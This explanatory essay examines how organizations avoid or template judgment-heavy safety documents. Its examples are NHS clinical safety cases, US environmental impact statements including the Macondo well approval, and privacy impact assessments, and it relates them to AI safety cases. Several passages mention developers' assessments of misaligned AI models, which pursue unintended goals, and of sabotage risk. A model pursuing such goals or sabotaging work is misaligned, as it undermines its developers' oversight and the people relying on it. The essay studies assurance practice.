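# Why organizations defer or template their hardest safety documents, and what that means for AI safety cases

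## What are the hardest safety documents, and how do organizations avoid writing them?

Assurance is the work of giving the people who must decide about a system, or live with it, justified confidence that it is safe enough. They may be regulators, boards, customers or neighbours, and the system may be a dam, a railway signal, a hospital's software or an artificial intelligence (AI) model. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines *security assurance* in its glossary as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Tests supply part of those grounds. The rest is an explanation of what could go wrong, how bad it would be, and why the people in charge find the remaining risk acceptable. Many safety regimes require somebody to write that explanation down.

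Writing a safety document does not guarantee that anybody thought about the danger. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety", which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms what the organization had already concluded. If organizations complete the easy safety documents and avoid the hard ones, a project may have a thick file that still doesn't address the danger.

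### The documents

An impact assessment analyzes whom or what a project or system may harm. The agency or company behind the project usually writes it, or pays a consultant to. Officials and often the public read it. It should be finished before anyone decides whether to go ahead and in what form, so that it can inform that decision.

A hazard analysis is an engineering study that lists how a system could cause harm, with the causes, severity and controls for each hazard. Engineers write it for designers and safety reviewers, who use it to decide what to change or guard against. Feakins and colleagues use "hazard" to mean a potential source of harm, and "risk" to mean the combination of the harm's probability and severity. Many teams also keep a hazard log, a running list of unresolved hazards.

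A threat model describes who or what could cause harm through a system, how, and with what result. Security engineers write threat models so that developers can choose defences. AI companies also use them to decide which dangerous abilities to test for. Feakins and colleagues treat "threat model" as roughly the AI field's term for what safety engineers call a hazardous event.

A model card is a short standard document in which developers describe an AI model's training, uses, evaluation and limitations, so that people considering the model can decide whether it suits their purpose. A system card is the longer report, including safety tests, that a frontier developer (a company building the most capable general-purpose models) publishes with a model. It should inform the decision to release the model, but outside readers see it only after the company has made that decision.

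A risk report is a developer's periodic written assessment of the severe risks its models pose. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires one every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and some that only staff can use. Company experts draft the report, which must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The report next goes to the board and a separate oversight trust, whose approval is needed only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models impose much of the risk anyway.

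In a safety case, the authors argue step by step that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and back each step with evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to build, buy, license or deploy the system. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, apply it earlier, during training. The company wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and calls a full safety case an aspiration. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, says that each of the senior leaders who review such a case can veto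 the run.

### What makes a document judgment-heavy

Some safety paperwork is dull but easy to check. An auditor can compare a hospital's software inventory with what is on its machines. A test log is complete when every planned test has a result, and a training record is complete when every staff member has an entry. The auditor can find gaps in all of these documents without knowing anything about medicine.

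Nobody can audit a hazard analysis the way they would audit an inventory. A hazard analysis is complete when it includes every serious way the system could hurt someone, and no master list of those exists. If one did, there would be little need for the analysis. The study protocol *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* draws the same distinction between two approaches to assurance. In a compliance approach, a developer shows that the product follows specific technical standards, and everyone then assumes it is safe. In a risk-based approach, the developer must show that it has understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently. The difficulty is in showing that it has understood all of them. Anthropic defends a claim of this kind in the part of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers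 did not intend. The claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient".

The authors must also name harms that the organization may cause. A record that fourteen nurses missed a course embarrasses a department for a week, but if an engineer writes that a product may kill people, a court can read that statement years later. The authors usually work for the organization they are assessing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, praises Anthropic's new reports as a gain in transparency but adds that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

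Somebody then has to decide how much risk is too much. In established safety engineering, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, engineers eliminate the hazards they can and reduce the likelihood or severity of the others, and then a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. What counts as "grossly" is a matter of judgment. Buhl and colleagues include a more precise limit in a sketch of a safety case for an imaginary model, where risk becomes unacceptable once the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million. Whoever signs off on such a limit has to defend both the number and the estimate that the system stays below it.

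A judgment-heavy document is one whose quality depends on its authors' judgment about harms and acceptability, with no simple test of completeness. This is a matter of degree. Deciding which hazards to include in a hazard log takes judgment, while keeping its columns up to date is clerical work. Similarly, developers filling in a model card already know the model's architecture but may have to think hard about its limitations.

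The balance can also shift over time, even where a company plans to rely on tests. In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a written case on misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold of ability in AI research. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

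### Five forms of avoidance

Suppose a hospital in England wants software to sort the patients in its emergency department. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) describes the two National Health Service (NHS) standards that are mandatory for digital products. The first requires the manufacturer to produce a safety case for the product, and a hospital must not buy the product without it. The second requires the hospital to produce a safety case for its own use of the product before switching it on. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, must do the assessment.

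The triage software reads what the nurse types at the desk, along with pulse and blood pressure, and gives each patient a priority from one to five. The safety case has to establish how often the software will send somebody with a heart attack or sepsis to the back of the queue, and how often the hospital is willing to accept that. The department sees 60,000 people a year, so an error rate of one patient in 2,000 would affect thirty people a year.

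The quickest way to avoid a full assessment is to classify a project or system as not needing one, which is called screening out. For example, a project manager ticks "administrative tool" on a one-page form, on the grounds that a nurse makes the final decision, and the clinical safety officer never sees the product. Official definitions leave some room for this. The original NHS specification covers any product that provides electronic information for health and social care, but Oskrochi and colleagues point out that later guidance adds the condition of "real-time or near-real-time direct care". Triage software meets both definitions, but a tool that drafts next week's bed plan might fall outside the newer one. Screening is reasonable when a product, such as a car-park barrier, doesn't need a clinical safety case, but it becomes avoidance when people choose the category to skip the work.

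A hospital buying software may agree that it needs a safety case but put it off. Deferral means writing the document after the decision it should inform, or never finishing it. For example, the board signs the contract in March, ninety nurses take the training over the summer, and the safety officer starts writing the safety case a week before the launch. If the officer then finds that the software does badly with patients who cannot describe their symptoms, the hospital has to cancel the launch. If the officer had found this in February, the hospital would only have had to add a requirement to the tender.

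Templating means filling a document with standard text that does not vary with the risk. The supplier offers a finished safety case from another hospital, with a blank for the name. The copied text relies on a senior doctor to catch the software's mistakes at night, but this hospital has no senior doctor in the department after ten. Some reuse is proper, and the NHS rules allow it. A manufacturer can use one safety case for every hospital that buys its product, but each hospital must assess its own circumstances. For example, a paragraph on how the software encrypts its data could be identical in fifty hospitals and correct in all of them.

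Even a conscientious author who copies nothing can avoid the difficult question by narrowing, which means drawing the document's scope to exclude it. The safety officer defines the scope as "performance in adult patients when staff use the software as the supplier intends", and does excellent work within it. That scope excludes children, as well as the Monday evening when the queue reaches the door and the nurses stop checking what the software suggests. Narrowing is hard to tell from honest focus because every analysis needs a boundary. Feakins and colleagues find the same difficulty in writing on AI safety cases. One framework they examine covers only catastrophes, on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with badly specified goals is a hazard only if it could do that much harm, and who should decide.

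Vagueness means wording a claim so that no later event could show it wrong. For example, "Residual risk is low and clinicians will monitor performance as appropriate" would still stand whether thirty patients or three hundred waited too long next year. A specific version would be "The software will place at most twelve seriously ill patients a year in the two lowest categories; the head of emergency medicine counts them monthly and switches it off at the thirteenth." The hospital could learn something from this version because it could turn out false within months.

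Researchers can detect some of these forms of avoidance far more easily than others. They can use a records request to find documents that are missing or dated after the contract, and software to find copied passages. But a reader has to know emergency medicine to notice that a scope leaves out the important patients. There will therefore be more statistics on missing and late documents than on narrow or vague ones, even if narrow or vague ones are more common.

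Such statistics exist for the NHS. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organizations in early 2025, and 204 replied. In the median organization that gave usable figures, 25.6% of the digital technologies in use had both legally required safety cases. Across all deployments with assurance data, 70.1% had no documented assurance. Some organizations seem to have defined digital technologies narrowly, since three NHS trusts reported only three each, while the median trust reported 49. The figures are self-reported and show only whether a safety case was on file, not whether it was any good. A safety case might be missing because the organization screened the technology out, deferred the work or lost the file.

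### The claim to be tested

The claim is that the more judgment a safety document needs, the more likely it is to be missing, late, copied, narrow or vague. The NHS figures are consistent with this but can't establish it, because Oskrochi and colleagues asked only about safety cases. If the same hospitals were also missing 70% of their fire-door inspection records, the likely explanation would be that hospitals neglect paperwork in general, regardless of how much judgment it needs.

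It would count against the claim if organizations neglected easy and hard documents equally, or if they used standard text only where the facts are standard, as with the encryption paragraph, and wrote new text wherever the risk differed. If independent reviewers examined the projects that organizations had screened out and agreed with nearly all the decisions, a high screening rate would be a sign of effective screening rather than avoidance. Some organizations have also chosen not to use an available exemption. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, so that rule did not require it to write the misalignment case. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk because it did not want to rely solely on its own subjective assessments.

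Other explanations could produce the same pattern. Judgment-heavy documents tend to be long and expensive, so a staff shortage might delay them first even if nobody minded making the judgments. Penalties also differ. A court can halt a road project over a poor environmental statement, while a developer may face no penalty for a thin model card. Skipping some of these documents may also do little harm, even if it perhaps breaks a rule. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

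Comparing whole documents can separate these explanations only roughly. Comparing parts of the same document works better because the author, deadline and penalty are the same for the easy parts and the hard ones. If developers fill in a model card's architecture field but leave its limitations field blank, cost and law explain less of the difference, and judgment becomes a more likely cause. If they leave both fields blank equally often, that is evidence against judgment as the cause.

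## How often are environmental impact statements avoided, copied or left vague?

Environmental impact statements are a good first test of the claim because they are public, there are thousands of them, and researchers have been checking them since the 1980s. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since January 1970, requires US federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of a project before committing to build, fund or permit it. An agency that has honestly described the damage may still go ahead, even if a less harmful option exists, so most of the Act's value depends on how good the description is.

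### Three levels of review

Most federal actions never get a full statement. The lightest level of review is the categorical exclusion, which covers kinds of action that an agency has listed as normally having no significant effect, such as repairing a fence or funding laboratory research. When a proposal fits the list, the agency records that and finishes its review, usually within days or weeks.

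If nothing on the list fits, and the agency expects no significant effect or is unsure, it writes an environmental assessment. This shorter study ends in either a "finding of no significant impact" or a decision to write the full environmental impact statement. The full statement is for actions likely to have significant effects. The agency compares alternatives, publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and other agencies, and answers them in a final version.

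An agency can also avoid the full statement for a project that would otherwise need one by promising to mitigate the harm. If a new road would drain a wetland, for example, the agency can promise to create another nearby, conclude that the remaining effect is insignificant, and stop at the assessment. Lawyers call this a mitigated finding of no significant impact. It may be the best thing the Act does, if the agency builds the new wetland and the wetland works. But it also lets the agency skip the more demanding document based on a forecast that may never be checked.

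Officials have good reason to prefer the lighter levels of review. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a report for the Clean Air Task Force, which promotes zero-emission energy, found that a standard environmental assessment for low-carbon energy took a median of 421 days and a standard impact statement took 1,087. The two groups cover different projects, so paperwork doesn't explain the whole gap. GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Department of Energy paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per impact statement between 2003 and 2012.

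For a long time nobody had counted how often agencies use each level of review. The auditors could only pass on an estimate from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act. It put exclusions at about 95% of reviews, assessments at less than 5% and full statements at less than 1%. Zapatka and Landau used a collection of more than 120,000 NEPA documents that a government laboratory had made searchable. Of roughly 32,000 reviews involving energy, 91% were categorical exclusions.

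The two figures roughly agree, but the new one mostly reflects two agencies. The Department of Energy (96% exclusions) and the Bureau of Land Management (87%) supplied nearly all the energy reviews in the collection, which has few exclusions from other agencies.

### Avoidance or correct sorting?

Many of the exclusions behind the 91% rate cover administrative tasks, research grants and other small actions that involve no construction, so the rate doesn't mean that 91% of power stations escape scrutiny. If an agency wrote a full statement for each of these actions, it would have less time for the projects that matter.

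Among the solar projects in the collection, Zapatka and Landau found that those with more generating capacity were more likely to get an assessment or a full statement. This is rough evidence that agencies weren't mainly using exclusions to avoid work, since they would have had most reason to exclude the big projects, where statements are longest and opposition is fiercest. Some exclusions were attached to solar plants of over 500 megawatts, but these covered actions such as transmission approvals and minor modifications, so the capacity figure described the related plant rather than the action being approved.

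This is evidence against the claim that high exclusion rates show avoidance. But, as Zapatka and Landau acknowledge, capacity is a proxy for harm, and the data record which level of review an agency chose, not whether the action qualified for it. A small project would appear correctly classified even on a site where it could do serious harm, and so would a class of dangerous projects that the agency put on its exclusion list decades ago and has never reviewed since.

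### The Macondo well

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out under about 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig died, and the government estimated that nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. A year earlier, the Minerals Management Service, the Interior Department agency that both leased the seabed and regulated the drilling, had approved BP's exploration plan under a categorical exclusion.

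An August 2010 report by the Council on Environmental Quality traced the Service's environmental reviews leading up to the Macondo well. In April 2007 the Service finished one impact statement for its five-year national leasing programme and another for eleven planned lease sales in the Gulf. In October 2007 it wrote an environmental assessment for the sale at which BP later bought the Macondo block. These were programmatic reviews, which analyze a whole programme so that later reviews can build on them and concentrate on the individual site. But in April 2009 the Service approved the well itself under an exclusion that dated from the 1980s, before deepwater drilling was common.

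Agencies call this arrangement tiering, and it works if each question gets an answer at some level. Zapatka and Landau recommend more of it, having found that impact statements which build on a programmatic review take a median of 593 days. At Macondo, no review analyzed a large blowout in depth. The broad reviews treated a catastrophic spill as too improbable for that. One of them estimated the most likely large spill at 4,600 barrels, the *Washington Post* reported in May 2010. The actual spill was about a thousand times larger. A site review might have examined the effects of a three-month blowout at this particular well, but the exclusion meant there was no site review. A notice from the Service had also exempted BP from the usual requirement to describe a blowout scenario in its exploration plan.

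The National Commission that President Obama appointed to investigate the disaster described the pressures behind the exclusion in its January 2011 report. The law gave the Service thirty days to decide on an exploration plan, far too little time for an impact statement. The Service also had few staff and was responsible for bringing in revenue from leases. The exclusion was therefore partly a way to cope with an impossible deadline rather than an attempt to hide the danger, but people near the well faced the same risk either way.

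BP had also filed an oil spill response plan, which a separate law, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, requires. The Service approved the plan, which covered all of BP's operations in the Gulf of Mexico. It listed walruses, sea otters and seals among the sensitive wildlife that a spill might threaten, though none of them live there. According to the Commission, the plan also named a scientist as a wildlife expert who had died several years before BP submitted it, and the web address it gave for a spill contractor led to a Japanese entertainment site.

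The walruses in BP's plan presumably came from a plan for Alaska. At a House hearing in June 2010, members compared BP's plan with those of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell, and found them nearly identical, with the same wording in places. Three of the other four also mentioned walruses. The same contractor had worked on the plans.

The plan's claim about recovery capacity was worse than its mention of walruses, which made the headlines but would have done no harm in an otherwise sound plan. According to the plan, BP and its contractors could recover nearly half a million barrels of oil a day. Skimming vessels actually collected about 3% of the oil over the entire spill. Anyone defending the half-million figure for a specific well in specific weather would have had to find out how skimmers perform at sea.

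A full impact statement probably would not have prevented the blowout. The Commission traced the immediate causes to a failed cement job and a misread pressure test, both in the last days before the explosion, and no environmental reviewer would have been on the rig. But a serious analysis of a large spill could have exposed the weaknesses in the response plan, and perhaps led somebody to build the capping equipment that engineers had to improvise that summer. In August 2010 the Interior Department restricted its use of exclusions for deepwater wells.

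Macondo is a single case, well known because it went wrong, so it can't show how many exclusions are bad decisions. But it does show why counting exclusions settles little, since this well and a fence repair would each count as one.

### Copied text

The response plans were nearly identical. Two teams have used software to measure how common copying is in the impact statements themselves, and their conclusions seem hard to reconcile.

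*Recycled text and risk communication in natural gas pipeline environmental impact assessments* (Hileman, Angst and colleagues, 2021) examines 46 large gas pipelines that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved between 1997 and 2019. Landslides can rupture pipelines, and one of the 46, the Leach XPress line in West Virginia, exploded after a landslide within six months of opening. The pipelines are built to much the same standards, so most of the difference in landslide risk comes from the ground they cross. Half of them crossed no high-risk terrain, while the Mountain Valley Pipeline crossed more than 225 miles of it. If each assessment described the risk to its own pipeline, the text should differ between pipelines with different risks.

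The team took the section on geologic hazards from each document and kept only the sentences that mentioned landslides or related terms. Two documents had none, which left 44 texts and 946 possible pairs. To compare a pair, they first gave each word in each text a weight:

weight = (times the word occurs in the text) × ln(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word)

A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero, because ln 1 = 0, while a word that is frequent in one text and rare elsewhere gets a high weight. Each text becomes a list of these weights, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The score runs from 0, for no distinctive words in common, to 1, for the same distinctive words in the same proportions. The measure ignores word order, but the passages with high scores were almost identical. The team also scored how similar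 two pipelines were in their mileage of high-risk terrain, and subtracted this score from the first. A large positive result means that two documents use very similar language to describe very different risks.

Thirteen pairs stood out, with results between 0.41 and 0.7. Other similarities are easier to see by reading the statements. Those for the Mountain Valley Pipeline and the Constitution Pipeline introduce landslides with nearly the same sentence about "several locations" near the route, followed by a list of mileages. Mountain Valley's list gives about 203 miles with high landslide incidence and high susceptibility, while Constitution's gives about 40 miles of moderate to low susceptibility and rates the rest low. A reader with only one of the statements could not tell from the wording whether its figures were alarming. The statements for the ETC Tiger Pipeline and the Midcontinent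 Express also committed the builders to the same precautions in the same words, although ETC Tiger crossed no high-risk terrain and Midcontinent Express crossed about 85 miles of it.

Hileman and colleagues conclude that similarity of text does not correspond closely to risk, which makes it harder for readers to tell dangerous projects from safe ones. Their examples support this, but their statistics are weaker evidence. Their model predicted how similar two texts should be from the pipelines' locations, risk levels and number of landslide sentences, and 7% of pairs were more similar than its 86% range allowed. But an 86% range leaves 14% outside it, about half of that above, so if the range was meant to cover individual pairs, chance alone would produce roughly 7%. The riskier pipelines also had more sentences about landslides, so the people who wrote the assessments were not oblivious to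 the danger. The copied passages gave the correct mileages for each project, but repeated the explanation around those numbers, which should help readers interpret them.

Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri (2022), in *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, studied a much wider sample of 1,015 impact statements that 22 agencies published between 2013 and 2020. They used local document alignment, which searches for stretches of matching text in documents that may otherwise have little in common. They then modelled how the amount of matching varied with the agency, the authors, the project's type and location, and whether a consulting firm had taken part. According to the notes to their dataset, *Plain-text conversions of U.S. Final Environmental Impact Statements from 2013-2020* (2021), they left out cases where one agency simply adopted another's statement, and kept only one version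 when two agencies filed almost the same document for a shared project. These cases would have looked like extreme copying, although they reflected sensible cooperation between agencies.

They found that agencies reused text mainly when there was a clear substantive reason to, or when the statements shared authors or consultants. They concluded from this that agencies largely do not just go through the motions of compliance.

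Both findings can be true, because the teams asked different questions. Scott and colleagues asked what explains copying across whole statements, and much of a statement ought to be standard, such as the legal background, the description of a river basin and the method for measuring noise. Hileman and colleagues asked whether the wording of one hazard passage changes when the hazard does. An agency could have good reason to copy 300 pages of a statement but not the two pages on landslides. The pipeline documents also came from a single agency that repeatedly approves the same kind of project, so one would expect stock phrases to build up. The most similar documents came in clusters from the same few years and often the same region, which is consistent with shared authorship as the explanation.

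Shared authorship explains copying but doesn't excuse it. If a consultant pastes an old landslide passage into a new statement, the model accounts for the copying, but a reader near the new pipeline still gets a passage about a different hillside. Scott and colleagues' conclusion is therefore a little more generous than their second situation warrants. Their study is still the largest on the question, and it counts against any sweeping claim that impact statements are boilerplate. Agencies also have a reason to be careful. *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents* (Ulibarri, Marantz and Scott, 2019), a conference abstract for the same project, notes that courts have repeatedly condemned the use of boilerplate.

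### Predictions that nobody can check

Text written from scratch can also be useless if it commits the author to nothing. For Environment Canada's conference volume *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), Paul Culhane and his field teams checked for this by comparing the forecasts in impact statements with what had happened years later. They chose 29 American projects, including dams, highways, nuclear facilities, forest plans and housing estates, from a random sample of statements filed in the mid-1970s. The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts.

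Of the 1,105 forecasts, fewer than a quarter gave a number for the future effect. Almost two-thirds were purely verbal, and most of the rest predicted no impact. Some forecasts don't need a number, such as a prediction that a highway will displace the people whose houses are in its path. It is more telling that nearly half of the forecasts did not address how significant the effect would be. When the writers did judge significance, they called an effect insignificant seven times as often as they called it significant. Only one forecast included a numerical probability.

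Culhane then checked 239 of the predicted impacts against records, measurements and interviews. He rated 65 as close to the forecast. Another 64 fell "within range" of a forecast too vague to be proved wrong. For example, the statement for a housing project in St. Paul, Minnesota, predicted that the local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the new children. That forecast would have been right whether enrolment at the nearest school dropped or doubled from 300 to 600.

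Only 15 impacts flatly contradicted the forecast. In one case, a 1977 statement for a Virginia housing estate beside a police firing range said there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting the range. In April 1983, military police hit several of the houses with stray .45-calibre rounds. Because the statement had made a specific claim, the neighbours and a federal court could identify what it got wrong.

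The audit also makes it possible to compare easy and hard parts of the same documents. Culhane rated each forecast's accuracy from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.80. Promises of mitigation, where the agency only had to do what it had announced, scored 3.28. For example, army engineers blasting rock near Boston promised to keep vibration at the nearest building below a set limit, and hired a consultant who measured it at every blast. Forecasts of controversial impacts scored worst, at 2.29. This pattern would appear if the claim were true, but also if controversial subjects were simply harder to forecast, even for someone trying their best.

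British results are similar, though somewhat better. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions for 28 projects in the United Kingdom. They could audit 488 of them, and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly so. They could not check the other 377, or 44%. Vague writing was one of the main reasons, along with missing data and effects that depended on timing. A forecast can help improve later ones only if someone collects the data needed to check it, and agencies often hadn't. Culhane had the same problem with missing data, particularly for physical and biological effects, which are the Act's main subject.

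Both audits found few unpredicted impacts. Wood and colleagues counted six, and Culhane's teams found three, only one of them harmful. So writers of impact statements seem to be fairly good at listing what will happen in the ordinary course of events, but much less willing to specify how much, how likely or how bad. Culhane still considered the school forecast perfectly reasonable by common sense, and argued that the Act's main benefit is to open agencies' decisions to outside scrutiny, which doesn't depend on how many numbers a statement contains.

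This defence doesn't cover rare disasters, because fifty-seven projects are far too few to be likely to include a one-in-a-thousand event. An audit of typical Gulf wells before 2010 would have found the Service's spill forecasts quite accurate.

### The duty to describe the worst case

For eight years federal rules dealt with this problem directly. The Council's 1978 regulations applied when an agency lacked important information about a possible harm and couldn't get it, because the research would cost too much or nobody knew how to do it. To go ahead anyway, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk, include a "worst case analysis" in its statement, and indicate how probable the worst case was.

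This requirement forced agencies to make judgments where they lacked facts. Agencies disliked it, but courts enforced it. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court faulted the Army Corps of Engineers for not analyzing the total loss of a tanker's cargo under a plan to bring supertankers into Galveston Bay in Texas.

The Council withdrew the requirement in 1986. It argued that critics could always think of a worse case, and that agencies were spending their effort on speculation. The replacement rule required agencies to state what information was missing, summarize the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the "reasonably foreseeable" harms. These explicitly included low-probability catastrophes, provided the analysis rested on credible evidence, not conjecture.

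The Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had issued a permit for a ski resort in Washington State, in the path of a migrating herd of mule deer. It expected a modest loss of deer, while the state's game department feared that the herd might shrink by half. An appeals court held that the Forest Service had to analyze the worst case and have a finished plan for mitigating the damage. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed both holdings. It decided that the Act itself had never required a worst-case analysis, and that the Council was entitled to replace its own rule for a considered reason. An impact statement had to discuss mitigation, but the agency did not have to adopt a plan. Justice Stevens wrote that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" action.

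The 1986 rule change did not lead directly to Macondo. The replacement rule still covered improbable catastrophes, and there was credible evidence for this one, since the Ixtoc I well had spilled about three million barrels into the Mexican part of the Gulf in 1979. The Minerals Management Service could have analyzed such a blowout under the new rule and arguably should have. But the change let agencies avoid a previously mandatory question by deciding that the event was not reasonably foreseeable. The Council's concern about speculation also had merit, because a worst case without a probability is of little use to a decision-maker. Culhane found only one numerical probability, which suggests that agencies rarely supplied them.

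### Length, lawsuits and the new rules

In *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), the law professor Bradley Karkkainen argued that impact statements can be long even when agencies avoid the hard questions, because agencies write with a possible court challenge in mind. A judge who isn't a biologist can easily see that a topic is missing but can't easily tell when the analysis is poor. Agencies therefore protect themselves by including everything, relevant or not, which obscures the analysis that might have influenced the decision. The same fear makes mitigated findings attractive, because they let agencies avoid the expensive statement altogether. Karkkainen thought these findings might do a good deal for the environment, since developers reduce the damage in order to qualify, but he objected that agencies seldom checked whether the mitigation had worked.

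The argument can hold even though GAO counted only 94 new cases in 2011, because a few costly lawsuits would be enough. It also fits the Council's review of the Act's first 25 years, quoted in *Reader-Friendly Environmental Documents*. The review concluded that what statements often lacked was "not raw data, but meaning", by which the Council meant a clear comparison of the choices. Long statements can also be narrow. *A "Full and Fair" Discussion of Environmental Impacts in NEPA EISs* (Langberg, 2014) surveyed forty statements and found that agencies did not rigorously assess effects that some other environmental law would later regulate. For example, readers learn that a project will need a water permit, but the analysis of the water comes after the public has commented.

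Advice to keep statements short had little effect. The Council on Environmental Quality's regulations recommended a normal limit of 150 pages for a final statement, or 300 for an unusually complex one, but statements completed between 2013 and 2018 averaged over 600 pages, excluding appendices (Council on Environmental Quality, 2020). An earlier count found that the appendices to final statements averaged another 1,037 pages, with a median of 432 (Council on Environmental Quality, 2019).

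In 2023 Congress made page limits binding in the Fiscal Responsibility Act. An assessment may run to 75 pages and an impact statement to 150, or 300 in cases of "extraordinary complexity". Zapatka and Landau measured the length of reviews for energy projects before and after the law, counting 500 words as a page and leaving out appendices. The median impact statement fell from 260 pages to 212, and the mean from 317 to 269. Assessments hardly changed, because most were already short enough. About 35% of the impact statements finished after the law passed still exceeded the 300-page limit. Many of those reviews had begun under the old rules, so compliance may improve.

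These figures don't show whether the statements got better, because Zapatka and Landau did not measure quality. They also did not look at the appendices, which the page limits don't cover and where an agency can put whatever it has cut. On Karkkainen's account, a page limit alone does not address the underlying cause. An agency that still fears a court challenge will keep its defensive material somewhere, and if it has to drop something, it is as likely to cut the awkward discussion of an uncertain risk as the list of local birds.

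In May 2025, the Supreme Court addressed agencies' fear of judicial review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after producing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court rejected the statement for neglecting the additional oil drilling and refining the railway would cause. All eight justices who took part sided with the board. Writing for the majority, Justice Kavanaugh told courts to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of their analysis, and held that an agency need not analyze the effects of separate projects. Like Karkkainen, he blamed aggressive judicial review for making agencies write ever longer statements.

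If the diagnosis is right, statements should now get shorter. But the ruling also makes it much less legally risky for an agency to leave a difficult effect outside a statement's scope. The data end in 2025, which is too early to show either result.

The Council has also repealed its general regulations. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order on which they were based. The repeal took effect on 11 April 2025, and the Council confirmed it in a final rule in January 2026. It removed the official definition of a page, although the page limits remain in the statute. Each agency now writes its own procedures. EPIC, an environmental advocacy group in California, complains that the agencies have often done so without inviting public comment on the drafts. In September 2026 Zapatka and Landau wrote that agencies had also loosened their requirements for scientific analysis and for creating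 and using categorical exclusions.

The Council repealed the 1986 wording on catastrophes along with the rest of the regulations that contained it. Federal agencies must still cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects, because Congress wrote that phrase into the Act in 2023, but no government-wide regulation now specifies that these effects can include improbable disasters.

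## Why are privacy impact assessments late or missing?

Congress roughly modelled the privacy impact assessment on the environmental impact statement, as Bamberger and Mulligan point out in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008). Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires a federal agency to write a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys information technology that handles information about identifiable people, or starts a new electronic collection of such information from ten or more people.

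### What an agency must write

Most of what a privacy impact assessment must contain is information the system's designers should already have. The Act and 2003 guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget require the agency to describe what information it will collect, why, how it will use it, who else will receive it and how it will keep it secure. The agency must also explain what notice people will get and whether they can refuse.

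The agency must then analyze the risks to privacy, discuss alternatives, and identify the choices it made because of the assessment. An agency that settles the design before writing the assessment can't honestly complete that last part, because it has no choices left to make. The chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the document, and the agency publishes it where practicable. National security systems are exempt, and so are internal systems that hold information only about government staff.

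Agencies use a shorter form to decide which systems need a full privacy impact assessment. At the Department of Homeland Security, officials who plan a new or changed system that may affect privacy fill in a privacy threshold analysis, which describes the system, the information it collects, the people that information comes from and the intended use. The department's central Privacy Office then decides whether a full assessment is necessary. This gives some protection against teams wrongly exempting their own systems, as long as they submit the form and fill it in accurately.

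Under Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and which Britain kept after Brexit, companies and public bodies must do an assessment before starting any data processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. They must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what the risks are and how they will reduce them. If a high risk would remain, they must consult the regulator. They have no general duty to publish the assessment, but regulators can impose fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even so, England launched its Covid-19 Test and Trace programme, which collected the names and contacts of people with the virus, in May 2020 without an assessment of the whole programme. The pandemic was a better reason for haste than most, but this was still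 deferral. The government conceded in July that the assessment was missing, the BBC reported, after the Open Rights Group, a campaign organization, threatened to go to court. The health department said there was no evidence that anybody had used the data unlawfully.

### What the auditors found

*Data Mining* (2005), a US GAO audit, examined five federal systems that searched large collections of personal data for patterns. GAO chose them for their purposes and data sources, so they are not a random sample. The State Department's system, which analyzed staff spending on government charge cards, was exempt from the privacy impact assessment requirement because it was internal. The FBI's system, which helped to find foreign terrorists, was exempt by law but not under the bureau's own rules. It still had no assessment, which officials blamed on "competing priorities", and they had no date for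 finishing one.

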